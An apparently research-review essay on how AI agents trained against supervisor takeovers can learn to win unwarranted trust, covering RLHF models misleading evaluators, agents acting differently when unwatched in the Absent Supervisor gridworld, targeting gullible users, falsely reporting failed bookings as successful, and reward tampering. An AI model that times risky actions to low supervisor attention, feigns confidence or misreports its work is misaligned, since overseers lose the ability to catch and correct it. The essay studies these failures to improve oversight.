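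A second experiment comes close to testing an apology. The robot learned from its mistakes, and one version acknowledged each error and announced that it had updated its model. People followed its advice more often than that of versions that gave only a decision, or a decision with reasons. The increase seemed to come from advice *not* to wear the gear, where misplaced trust is fatal. People also made more correct decisions, so the extra trust appears to have been warranted. But this robot really had updated its model, and one that made the same announcement without learning might win the same trust, at least until it repeated the error.

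### Language models trained on approval

In these robot studies, researchers wrote the displays or derived them from the robot's calculations, but language models can learn such displays in training. Many are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers, trainers fit a reward model to predict those judgements, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

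Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models more correct or only more convincing. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers trained two versions of it, one with a reward model built for this task and one with a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbots. A second model wrote programs. The researchers then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

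Correctness barely improved after RLHF, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong output.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

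If accepting an output counts as not taking over, the last two columns show 1 − *h*. In the first row, *h* fell from 59% to 35%.

The evaluators were still careful after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the questions, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on the programs. But the outputs had become harder to judge. The question-answering model produced more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people look for first, and its incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

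A later review of the code casts doubt on how far these figures apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model in the question-answering task was not given the passage, so it could not assess whether an answer was right. The language model was given so little of the passage that about 86–88% of the examples could not be answered from the text it received. With a newer model, the full text and some smaller changes, accuracy under the general reward rose from 49% to 72%. In the programming task, a cap on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

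Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But in the original setup, the model could seldom work out the right answer and its judge could not recognise one, so persuasion was almost the only thing the model could learn. When both could see the passage, the model got more reward by learning to be right. A supervisor who watches a robot through one narrow camera, or approves code she has no time to read, is closer to the original setup than to the corrected one.

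Other studies have found results similar to those of Wen and colleagues. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with true statements). *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for how far they shifted a listener's belief, which is about as close as this research comes to rewarding an agent for trust itself. With stubborn listeners, the number of fabricated claims on one test set rose from about one per conversation to more than six. A supervisor who is harder to convince but no better at checking claims may therefore get more fabrication.

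Training can favour a confident tone in the same way. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and reward models tend to favour certainty over accuracy. The models examined in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) seldom expressed uncertainty unprompted. When asked how confident they were, they overused expressions of certainty, even for wrong answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites evidence that models answering in English are less accurate when they use markers of certainty. A supervisor who relied on such markers would step in at the wrong times more often than one who ignored them. Much of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced, so the size of the problem in current models is uncertain.

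### From approval to takeovers

Trainers rewarded all these models for approval, ratings or changed beliefs rather than for avoiding takeovers. The results carry over to takeovers only if the agent's messages reach the supervisor before she decides whether to step in, the messages affect her decision, and training adjusts the messages along with the actions. RLIF's robot arm fails the last condition because it only outputs movements. A coding agent that writes a summary of each edit could meet all three.

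The failures must also go unpenalized. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that an answer that looks sourced can be told apart from one that is sourced only by checking, and that this laborious step is skipped when preferences are collected. It is also skipped when takeovers are penalized, unless the supervisor checks.

The effect may be stronger with takeovers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to give a verdict on every output and were paid more for correct ones. A supervisor can do nothing, so a reassuring message may keep her from looking at all. On the other hand, many failures in physical work are obvious. If a robot says it is sure about the glass and then drops it, the supervisor has less reason to trust its next announcement.

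*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such feedback matters. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed some language models to argue for the correct answer every time and others to argue for the wrong one.

| | Persuaded by the always-correct model | Persuaded by the always-wrong model |
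|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| Participants got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a model gained no advantage from having been right. People also tended to rely on models heavily at first, and to rely on them less only when they saw evidence of errors. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, the agent began at a trust of 0.50 and had to build it up. An agent that people trust from the start because it speaks fluently has less to gain from easy successes and more to gain from hiding its failures.

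Conversation was much more persuasive than simply stating the answer, and flattery was the tactic most associated with success. People who enjoy effortful thinking were the most resistant, so an agent could also benefit from learning which people are easier to reassure.

### When a display helps the supervisor

The faulty reconnaissance robot shows that an agent can lower its takeover rate by talking and also leave its supervisor better off. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that language models could improve in the same way. They asked 301 people to estimate, from a model's explanations alone, how likely its answers were to be correct.

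The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while ratings from people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

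Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and people's confidence followed it closely. When they kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, though the effect was small and the type of explanation made no difference.

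A display of confidence helps the supervisor if it varies with the agent's actual chance of success, and otherwise misleads her. If attempts announced as "sure" succeed more often than those announced as "not sure", she can move her takeovers to the attempts that need them, which raises *h* relative to *g* in the takeover model. A display that is the same for good and bad attempts can only lower *h* and *g* together, and one that makes bad attempts look good lowers *h* most.

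The table below compares the two using the reconnaissance robot. Its last row is hypothetical and assumes a robot that always reports high confidence, and a supervisor who responds to all the robot's advice as participants responded to the honest robot's correct advice.

| What the faulty robot reports | Takeover rate | Unprevented failures |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 26% | 9% |
| Decision and honest confidence | 15% | 5% |
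| Decision and constant high confidence | 4% | 16% |

If the alternative were to report nothing, an agent penalized only for takeovers would first learn to report its confidence honestly, then switch to constant confidence. A trainer who saw the takeover rate fall from 26% to 15% to 4% would have no sign that the second step had undone the benefit of the first.

Stated confidence also needs to be higher for decisions that are more likely to be right. A robot that was right 83% of the time and attached "83% confident" to every decision would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it would not help the supervisor decide which buildings to worry about. A summary of the agent's policy should likewise help the supervisor identify the cases to worry about.

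A supervisor who sees the results should eventually stop being persuaded by an agent that always sounds confident. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people learn through repeated experience to correct for an AI's misleading confidence signals, adjusting both their general trust in the AI and how much weight they give to its stated confidence. To do this, they need to find out when the AI was wrong, like the participants in Jones and colleagues' study.

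People can fail to respond to an AI's confidence even when it is displayed accurately. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared four ways of presenting an AI's recommendations: with no confidence shown, or with confidence shown as a raw probability, a calibrated probability or a calibrated frequency. Higher confidence made people switch to the AI's answer more often only when it was shown as a calibrated frequency. People relied on the AI too much in all four conditions.

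A supervisor must also be able to use a warning. Most participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study knew little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions. Better wording helped them recognise which answers were likely to be wrong, but did not make their own answers more accurate. If a supervisor can't do the task, taking over prevents a failure only if it is safe to stop.

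## Risky actions moved to moments of low attention

A reassuring message only works if the supervisor reads it. An agent that can tell when she is distracted can also avoid takeovers by waiting until then to do anything she might stop.

The agent can learn to respond to indirect cues to the supervisor's attention, such as her gaze, how long she has been on shift, how slowly she answered the last prompt, and which supervisor is on duty. If an action brings fewer penalties when a certain cue is present, training makes the action more common with that cue and rarer without it, even if nobody has given the agent a concept of attention.

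### What the timing is worth

Suppose a shortcut fails 30% of the time. When the supervisor is watching, she takes over in 80% of cases, whether or not the attempt would have failed. If *w* is the chance that she is watching,

takeover rate = 0.8 × *w*

unprevented failures = 0.3 × (1 − 0.8 × *w*)

| When the agent takes the shortcut | Chance she is watching | Takeover rate | Unprevented failures |
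|---|---|---|---|
| High attention | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.084 |
| Low attention | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.252 |

Moving the shortcut to moments when the supervisor is paying less attention removes more than three quarters of the takeovers but triples the failures she doesn't prevent. Making the shortcut safer would not reduce takeovers, because she is as likely to stop a sound attempt as a failing one.

If the agent is penalized *K* for each takeover, waiting for a low-attention moment is worth 0.56*K*. An agent that also loses 0.01*K* for each idle step would wait up to 56 steps for such a moment.

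Even a poor cue to the supervisor's attention can help the agent avoid takeovers. Suppose the supervisor watches half the time, and the agent has a cue that is right about this 70% of the time. If the agent ignores the cue, its takeover rate on the shortcut is 0.40. If it takes the shortcut only when the cue suggests that she is distracted, the rate falls to 0.24.

A penalty *F* for each unprevented failure discourages this. Moving the shortcut avoids 0.56 takeovers but adds 0.168 failures, so the agent no longer gains from it once *F* is more than about 3.3 times *K*. The same condition applies to unwarranted trust, where the agent gains as long as its failure rate is below *K* / *F*.

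But this assumes that somebody records the failures. If the only record is what the supervisor sees, a failure counts only when she is watching and doesn't step in. Recorded failures are then 0.054 per attempt at high attention and 0.012 at low attention. The failure penalty therefore also favours the low-attention moment, so raising it makes the problem worse. A collision sensor, or any other check that runs without her, avoids this.

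The agent could also take a slower route that never fails and never leads to a takeover. Suppose the shortcut saves time worth *S* to the agent, but the agent loses that benefit if the supervisor takes over. The shortcut is then the better choice if *S* is more than about 2.6 times *K* when attention is high, or about 0.19 times *K* when attention is low. If *S* is between these two values, the agent does best to take the slow route when she is probably watching and the shortcut when she probably isn't. This is a form of adversarial state incentive, an incentive to steer towards situations in which oversight constrains the agent less.

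### The absent supervisor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* models this choice on a small grid. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The short path crosses a tile that deducts 30 points if a supervisor is present and nothing if she is absent. She has a 50% chance of being present in each episode, and the agent can observe whether she is there. The agent is supposed to take the long path every time, so a second score, hidden from the agent, deducts the 30 points in either case. The paper compares the problem to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

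The designers trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the payoffs for a recent version of the environment:

| Path | Reward, supervisor present | Reward, supervisor absent | Hidden score |
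|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 17 | 47 | 17 |
| Long | 41 | 41 | 41 |

An agent that can see whether the supervisor is there gets the most reward by taking the long path when she is present and the short path when she is away. Its reward then averages 44, while its hidden score, the one its designers care about, averages 29. Always taking the long path would give 41 on both, so the agent gains 3 points of reward and loses 12 points of hidden score.

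If the agent could not tell whether the supervisor was there, the short path would earn 32 on average and the long one 41, so it would do best to take the long path every time. The supervisor would not have to be present more often or impose a larger penalty. With these payoffs, the long path would be better as long as she was present in more than one episode in five. *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests random inspections for this reason.

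One objection is that the test is unfair, because the agent never observes the score that counts against it. The designers chose this deliberately because they expect such gaps between reward and intention in real safety-critical work, and they argue that some algorithms can find the right behaviour even with a misspecified reward. For someone training on takeovers, the objection also fairly describes the fault, which is that the agent loses no reward for stepping on the tile when nobody is there.

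*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models before any training on the task. The models received a text map of the grid and a list of available actions, but no explanation of the rewards. All four preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged a reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4.

That gap of about 15 points can't distinguish an agent that ignores its supervisor from one that exploits her absence. An agent that crosses the tile in every episode escapes a 30-point penalty half the time, so its gap is 15. An agent that crosses only when the supervisor is absent has the same gap, 44 against 29. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to compare the agent's behaviour with and without her.

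Çağatan and Zhao then trained four versions of the Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise the visible reward. Before training, the models scored near the minimum and showed no such gap. After it, the two better runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The largest model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The researchers conclude that the models settle on the shortcut before they discover the safe path. Finer feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer memory of past moves did not change this.

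The largest model's scores suggest that it learned to take the long path when supervised and the short one otherwise. It averaged a reward of 40 and a hidden score of 25. If the payoffs match Gallego's, an agent that always took the short path could average a reward of at most 32. This is an inference from two averages, in a run that stopped before training fully converged. If it is right, the largest model would look the safest of the four to anyone who saw only its supervised episodes.

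Gallego tested agents that learn by writing rules for themselves. In each of three rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash attempted the task three times, reflected on the results, and wrote instructions for the next round. Some agents saw only their reward. Others also got a warning whenever a step was worse on the hidden score than on the visible reward, which in this task happens only when the agent crosses the tile unsupervised.

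| Median hidden score in the last round | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions, no reflection | 17 | 17 |
| Reflection on reward only | 17 | 41 |
| Reflection on reward and warnings | 25 | 41 |

The paper's text gives the score with warnings as 41 for both models, but its results table gives Claude a median of 25, which matches one safe episode in three. Gallego also concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe, but in this environment it left Claude's median score unchanged and moved Gemini to the safe path. With only three runs per condition, none of these differences is reliable.

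The warnings are also hard to supply in practice, because someone or something has to notice when the agent crosses the tile while the supervisor is away. They must be fairly accurate too. In a test with Claude, adding false warnings to a fifth of the harmless steps brought the hidden score back down to 17.

### Treating silence as missing data

When the supervisor is absent, the lack of feedback misleads the agent because it counts as a good result. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that treats the lack of feedback as missing information instead. Its example is a household robot that gets its reward from the owner or from sensors in the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty even though the floor is wet.

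A monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP) has two parts. The environment produces a reward for every action, and the monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has a state of its own, such as whether the owner is home, and the agent may be able to change it, for instance by asking for feedback. At each step:

1. The agent chooses an action in the environment and an action towards the monitor.
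2. The environment produces a reward.
3. The monitor shows the agent this reward, possibly with errors, or shows a symbol that means "unobserved".
4. The agent may gain or lose something for using the monitor.

The agent's goal is to maximise the total of all environment rewards, seen and unseen, plus any reward or penalty for using the monitor. Parisi and colleagues write that the agent should not treat a missing reward as a sign that all behaviour is equally good, and that it should not learn to escape penalties by avoiding monitoring or damaging sensors.

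RLIF, by contrast, gives every step without a takeover a reward of 0, the highest available, even if the supervisor was out of the room. In the worked example, this makes the estimated penalty for the shortcut 0.72*K* at high attention and 0.16*K* at low attention. If the trainer marks unwatched steps as unobserved and estimates the penalty from the watched steps alone, it is 0.8*K* at both levels of attention. An agent that also applies this estimate to unwatched steps gains nothing by waiting for low attention. The change requires no new penalty, but the trainer has to know when the supervisor was watching.

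This works only under certain conditions. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, study agents that extend what they learn in monitored situations to unmonitored ones. For the simpler case in which the agent keeps a separate reward estimate for each situation and action, Mohammedalamen and Bowling list the assumptions under which those estimates become correct. Two of them matter most for takeovers:

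- Every reward must have some chance of being seen. An action that is possible only at night, when nobody is ever on duty, breaks this condition.
- Whenever the monitor shows a reward, it must be the true one. A supervisor who watches a flawed action and lets it pass because she trusts the agent breaks this condition, because the agent receives a 0 that it did not deserve.

Mon-MDPs can therefore correct for a supervisor who isn't looking, but not for one who looks and trusts too much.

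If the agent can never see a reward, its behaviour depends on what it assumes about that reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that must press a button before it can see what two coins are worth. If it assumes the best about unseen rewards, it takes the small coin, because it imagines that both coins are equally valuable and the small one is closer. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an agent that assumes the worst about rewards it can never observe, and so avoids the actions that lead to them. Such an agent would stay off a shortcut that no supervisor ever sees, but it would also avoid harmless actions that are never seen, which could make it much less useful on a night shift.

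### Learning which people to target

Supervisors also differ, and an agent that knows who is on duty can adjust its behaviour accordingly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model would learn to treat users differently when some of them rewarded bad behaviour.

They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and repeated three steps:

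1. The model talked with simulated users.
2. A second language model, playing the users, rated the replies.
3. Training made replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated ones less likely.

No real person took part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the users, except in one setting where GPT-4o-mini gave more realistic feedback. GPT-4o-mini also judged most of the harmful behaviour.

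In the main experiment on targeting, simulated users described a personal problem, such as a temptation to return to drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage the behaviour in those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice.

The model could tell gameable users from the others because it read a short profile of the user before each conversation. Gameable users were described as easily led, for example, and the others as independent. In one example, two profiles of the same short-tempered chef differed only in such traits. The trained model encouraged the independent chef to explore the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his staff and family were to blame.

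Real cues would rarely be so explicit. Follow-up experiments used less obvious cues and made half the users gameable. The model learned similar behaviour when the traits distinguishing the two groups were arbitrary, when users' first messages differed only subtly, and when only a later reply showed which group a user belonged to. In some of these cases, it was slightly worse at telling the groups apart.

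The experiment shows that an ordinary training method can produce a model that exploits a small group of users, if the model can recognise them and the reward favours exploiting them. It doesn't show how many real users would give such ratings, because Williams and colleagues built that tendency into the simulation. They argue that the tendency only has to be plausible for a small minority, since 2% of users was enough.

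These users were also paying attention, since they read the bad advice and liked it. A booking assistant in the same study comes closer to the problem of low attention. The user asked it to book a flight or a table, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. In training, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant lied less but learned to talk users out of booking.

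A trainer could easily miss targeted behaviour. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training. Random checks of conversations would not be much better. A sample of 100 would contain two conversations with gameable users on average, and 13% of such samples would contain none.

Williams and colleagues consider paid raters less exposed to manipulation than users, because the model usually doesn't know who will rate it and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. For the same reason, it may help to keep supervisors' names and shift times out of an agent's inputs. But a supervisor's reactions also reveal who she is, and an agent that remembers past takeovers may be able to tell whether the supervisor on duty is strict or lenient.

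The study offers no evidence that models learn to wear people down over a long interaction. Training on conversations of up to ten turns became unstable and did not increase harmful behaviour much compared with training on one or two turns.

### How a good record lowers attention

In these examples, the supervisor's attention doesn't depend on the agent's earlier behaviour. In practice, people watch a machine less once it has proved reliable. *Automation complacency* is poor monitoring of automation that usually works. In the review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

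A supervisor with limited time can sensibly watch a reliable agent less, provided the agent fails at the same rate whether or not she is watching. She estimates its reliability mostly from the times she was watching, and those times are unrepresentative if the agent's behaviour depends on her attention.

Suppose an agent takes a route that never fails when the supervisor is watching, and a shortcut that fails 30% of the time when she isn't. If she watches half the time and never learns of the failures she missed, she sees a perfect record, while the true failure rate is 15%. She reasonably responds to that record by watching less. Once she watches only a fifth of the time, the true failure rate is 24%, and the record she sees is still perfect. Watching more closely during the moments she already watches wouldn't help. To correct her view, she would have to discover failures afterwards or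 check at times the agent can't predict.

The available data on coding agents don't show a steady decline in attention. The reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study commented less as they gained experience, but the experienced Claude Code users in *From Delegation to Action Approval* interrupted the agent more often, even though they used automatic approval more.

If the experienced users had moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, how closely they look depends on what the agent shows them. They may scrutinize an unusual command in the middle of routine work less than a novice who approves every step would. An agent penalized for interruptions would then gain from taking risks where its work looks routine, even if it had no information about the user. Neither dataset shows agents doing this, and more interruptions from experienced users could also mean they catch more problems.

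An agent's behaviour can also increase the attention people pay to it. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, had students at the University of Texas at Austin train an agent to play Tetris. The students pressed one key to approve of the agent's last move and another to disapprove. One version of the agent chose moves it estimated to be worse whenever the student gave feedback less often. Students gave this version more feedback overall, though the effect on how well it learned to play was unclear.

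Knox and colleagues programmed this response to keep trainers engaged. The agent would not have learned it on its own, because it chose each move only to maximise the immediate feedback it predicted. An agent that plans ahead and loses reward for takeovers could instead learn to keep its supervisor inattentive. If visible mistakes bring the supervisor's attention back, the agent gains from avoiding them just before it takes a risk, and from making the risky action look as ordinary as possible.

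## Deciding whether it is manipulation or reward tampering

An agent that keeps its supervisor inattentive before taking a risk seems to be manipulating her. It also seems to be tampering with its reward, because her attention determines whether it gets a penalty. A behaviour can also be just one of these, since manipulation is something an agent does to a person and reward tampering is something it does to the process that produces its reward.

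Three robots from earlier sections serve as test cases:

- The *capable robot* clears the bottles first and then lifts the wine glass without ever dropping it.
- The *clumsy robot* also clears the bottles first, but drops the glass nine times in ten. Its only reward is a penalty for each takeover.
- The *always-confident robot* scouts buildings, gives wrong advice one time in six and reports high confidence every time.

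### Four criteria for manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) found that existing definitions of manipulation draw on four ideas: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The paper doesn't settle on a single definition, because each idea has problems.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward during training. All three robots have this incentive if they lose reward for takeovers. The capable robot would have it even under the team's score, because the team forfeits 3 points when a takeover happens at the glass. But a system may never act on its incentive, for instance because it had too little training to discover how.

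In this framework, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A planner with an explicit trust model qualifies because it compares plans partly by their effect on trust. Learned habits are harder to judge. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system adapts when its actions affect the world differently. For example, an engineer could retrain the bottle-clearing robots with simulated supervisors whose trust doesn't respond to bottles. If the robots no longer cleared the bottles first, they had probably been doing so for the effect on trust.

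Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. If she knows, the influence is persuasion when she agrees to it and coercion when she doesn't. Someone watching either bottle-clearing robot sees the order in which it clears objects but not the reason for that order. The capable robot's maker could announce that it starts with easy objects to show people how well it works, and the strategy would probably still succeed. The clumsy robot's strategy would probably fail if its maker announced that it starts with bottles so that nobody stops it at the glass.

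Asking people whether a system influenced them is a poor test of covertness. They may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

Under one definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the bottles raise the chance that she leaves the robot alone with the glass from 14% to 86%. The team then gains 0.72 × 3, or about 2.2 points, if the robot is capable, and loses 0.72 × 7.8, or about 5.6 points, if it is clumsy. The order of objects and the change in trust are the same in both cases.

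The always-confident robot is a harder case. By the earlier estimates, people would decide correctly about 81% of the time with this robot, compared with 72% if it reported no confidence and 92% if it reported its confidence honestly. It seems to help compared with silence, but unprevented failures rise from 9% to 16% of decisions. Whether the robot harms people depends on the baseline and on how much worse a fatal mistake is than a needless precaution.

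| | Capable robot | Clumsy robot | Always-confident robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes if it plans with a trust model | Yes if it plans with a trust model | Yes if it plans with a trust model |
| Covertness | Yes, but the strategy could survive disclosure | Yes, and disclosure would defeat it | Yes, and disclosure would defeat it |
| Harm | No | Yes | Yes, if fatal mistakes count most |

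By these criteria, the clumsy and always-confident robots manipulate people if they behave this way systematically, while the capable robot does something closer to persuasion. Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, which would include what the capable robot does. Carroll and colleagues object that, under this definition, software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn would also be manipulative, and it would be useless without that influence. The capable robot's choice of order is very similar to the software's.

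*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also leaves harm out of its definition of AI manipulation, which is covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. This could cover a passenger who doesn't know that her car loses reward for takeovers, but it would exclude the engineer who set the penalty, because the engineer knows the objective. That seems too narrow for training, since the engineer can know what increases the agent's reward and still not notice how the agent achieves it.

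### The objection that a robot has no intentions

"Manipulation" may seem the wrong word for anything a robot arm does, because the arm has no intentions in the everyday sense. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers the objection that an AI lacks the incentive and intention that manipulation requires. One reply is to infer the incentive and intention from the aims of the designers or the user, or from the purpose of the product. Another is to ask only whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law.

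An agent doesn't need a mind to have an incentive to win unwarranted trust. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines an instrumental goal as an event that the agent can cause and that increases its observed reward. Winning unwarranted trust meets both conditions if the agent's actions affect trust and greater trust means fewer penalties. A trainer can check this from the training setup alone.

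Intent still helps to rule out accidents. An agent that tries actions at random will sometimes reassure its supervisor, and one such event is hardly manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) keeps intent in its definition for this reason, but doesn't require human-like reasoning. Carroll and colleagues cite the view that even a human manipulator only needs an aim and recklessness about how to reach it. This fits an agent trained to reduce takeovers, because its reward doesn't depend on how it reduces them.

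The objection to the word "manipulation" is strongest when the word is used to assign blame. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, whatever one says about a system's intent. A trainer who knows that a takeover penalty can reward a robot for gaining unwarranted trust can foresee the result. By the negligence standard, the trainer is responsible for it even if "manipulation" is the wrong word for what the robot does.

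### The supervisor as part of the reward process

Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. This process includes the program that computes the reward, the information it receives and any means of updating the program.

*Reward function tampering* affects the program that computes the reward. The user relies on certain conditions, such as the agent not interfering with corrections, to make this program reward the intended task. The agent tampers if it makes one of these conditions fail. In a grid example, the agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent walks past a user, who corrects the function. An agent that walks around the user to avoid the correction is tampering.

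*RF-input tampering* changes the information that the reward function (RF) receives. In another version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds it sees in the goal area, and the agent can add fake diamonds to the view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Some variation in the view is normal, such as when a robot turns its head, so the agent is tampering only when it pushes the relationship between the task and the reward function's input outside the intended range.

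Managing the supervisor's trust can be either input tampering or reward function tampering, depending on how the trainer uses takeovers. RLIF's reward program gives −1 for a takeover and 0 otherwise. Its input is the supervisor's decision, so she serves as its sensor, as a camera might in another system. If unwarranted trust makes her miss failures she would otherwise have stopped, the agent has tampered with the input. When trainers instead fit a reward model to people's judgements, as in RLHF, unwarranted trust distorts the feedback used to train that model. Everitt and colleagues call this *feedback tampering* and count it as reward function tampering.

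To apply the definition, a trainer has to choose the intended range. One option is to set a minimum for *h*, the share of failing attempts that the supervisor stops. In an earlier example, ten easy successes lowered *h* from 75% to 50%. If the trainer's plan relied on the supervisor stopping at least 60% of failing attempts, those ten tasks would count as tampering.

This test gives an awkward result for the capable robot. When it clears the bottles, its supervisor also becomes less likely to stop a failing attempt, so she might react too late if its gripper wore out. Her response to failures has changed as much as it would have with the clumsy robot, although no failure has revealed it yet. A trainer could reasonably include this change in the intended range, because people should relax around a machine that works well. A narrower description of feedback tampering, which Carroll and colleagues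 quote from Everitt's work, also excludes the capable robot's case. It covers only feedback that "boosts agent reward but not user utility", and the capable robot increases both.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from other kinds of *gaming*, in which the agent seeks out situations that the reward function already misjudges. An agent that waits for its supervisor to look away and then takes a shortcut is gaming the reward in this way. If it also behaves well beforehand so that she will look away, it is influencing the reward process, which can be tampering.

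Everitt and colleagues analyse these incentives with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show how an agent's decisions can affect its reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a loss to the agent, draws on this work to argue that an agent has a "formally derived" incentive to modify any human process that stands between it and its goal. But according to Everitt and colleagues, the diagrams can show that an incentive is absent, never that it is present. Whether an agent gains from managing trust depends on numbers such as how strongly the supervisor reacts.

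The problem can persist even if the agent treats the supervisor's actions as evidence of what she wants instead of as reward. In *CIRL Wireheading* (tom4everitt, 2017), a supervisor prefers one state to another and tries to leave the state she dislikes. The agent misreads her action there, concludes that she likes the state and stays in it. In the comments, tom4everitt agrees that a human who acts irrationally could be modelled in much the same way. A supervisor who doesn't step in because she trusts the agent more than she should could also mislead it like this.

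### When the supervisor's standards change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study rewards that depend on a person's cognitive state, θ. This state includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it can include her trust. Takeover penalties resemble what they call *real-time reward*, in which the person's state at each moment determines how she judges that moment:

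total reward = sum over *t* of R_θ(*t*)(situation, action, next situation)

The agent can increase this total by doing better work or by putting the person in a state where she judges the same work more kindly.

Carroll and colleagues prove that this creates an incentive in a simplified case with two cognitive states and a change that can't be reversed. If the planning horizon is long enough and the agent can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, every optimal policy makes the change. A supervisor who permanently went from stopping half of an agent's risky tasks to stopping a quarter would fit this condition. But a real supervisor's trust can fall again when she sees failures, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

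The 2024 paper also shows why harm can be hard to define. In one example, a recommender system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates this influence at −100 beforehand and +100 afterwards. No policy is best by both standards, and the mathematics doesn't determine which rating should count.

Trust usually avoids this difficulty, because it is an expectation that can be right or wrong. A wary supervisor and a trusting one both want the glass to survive, and a count of broken glasses shows whose estimate was better. The difficulty returns when takeovers reflect taste. A passenger who used to take over when her car braked hard may get used to it after a few months. She would have objected to this change beforehand but wouldn't afterward, and crash statistics can't show which preference is right.

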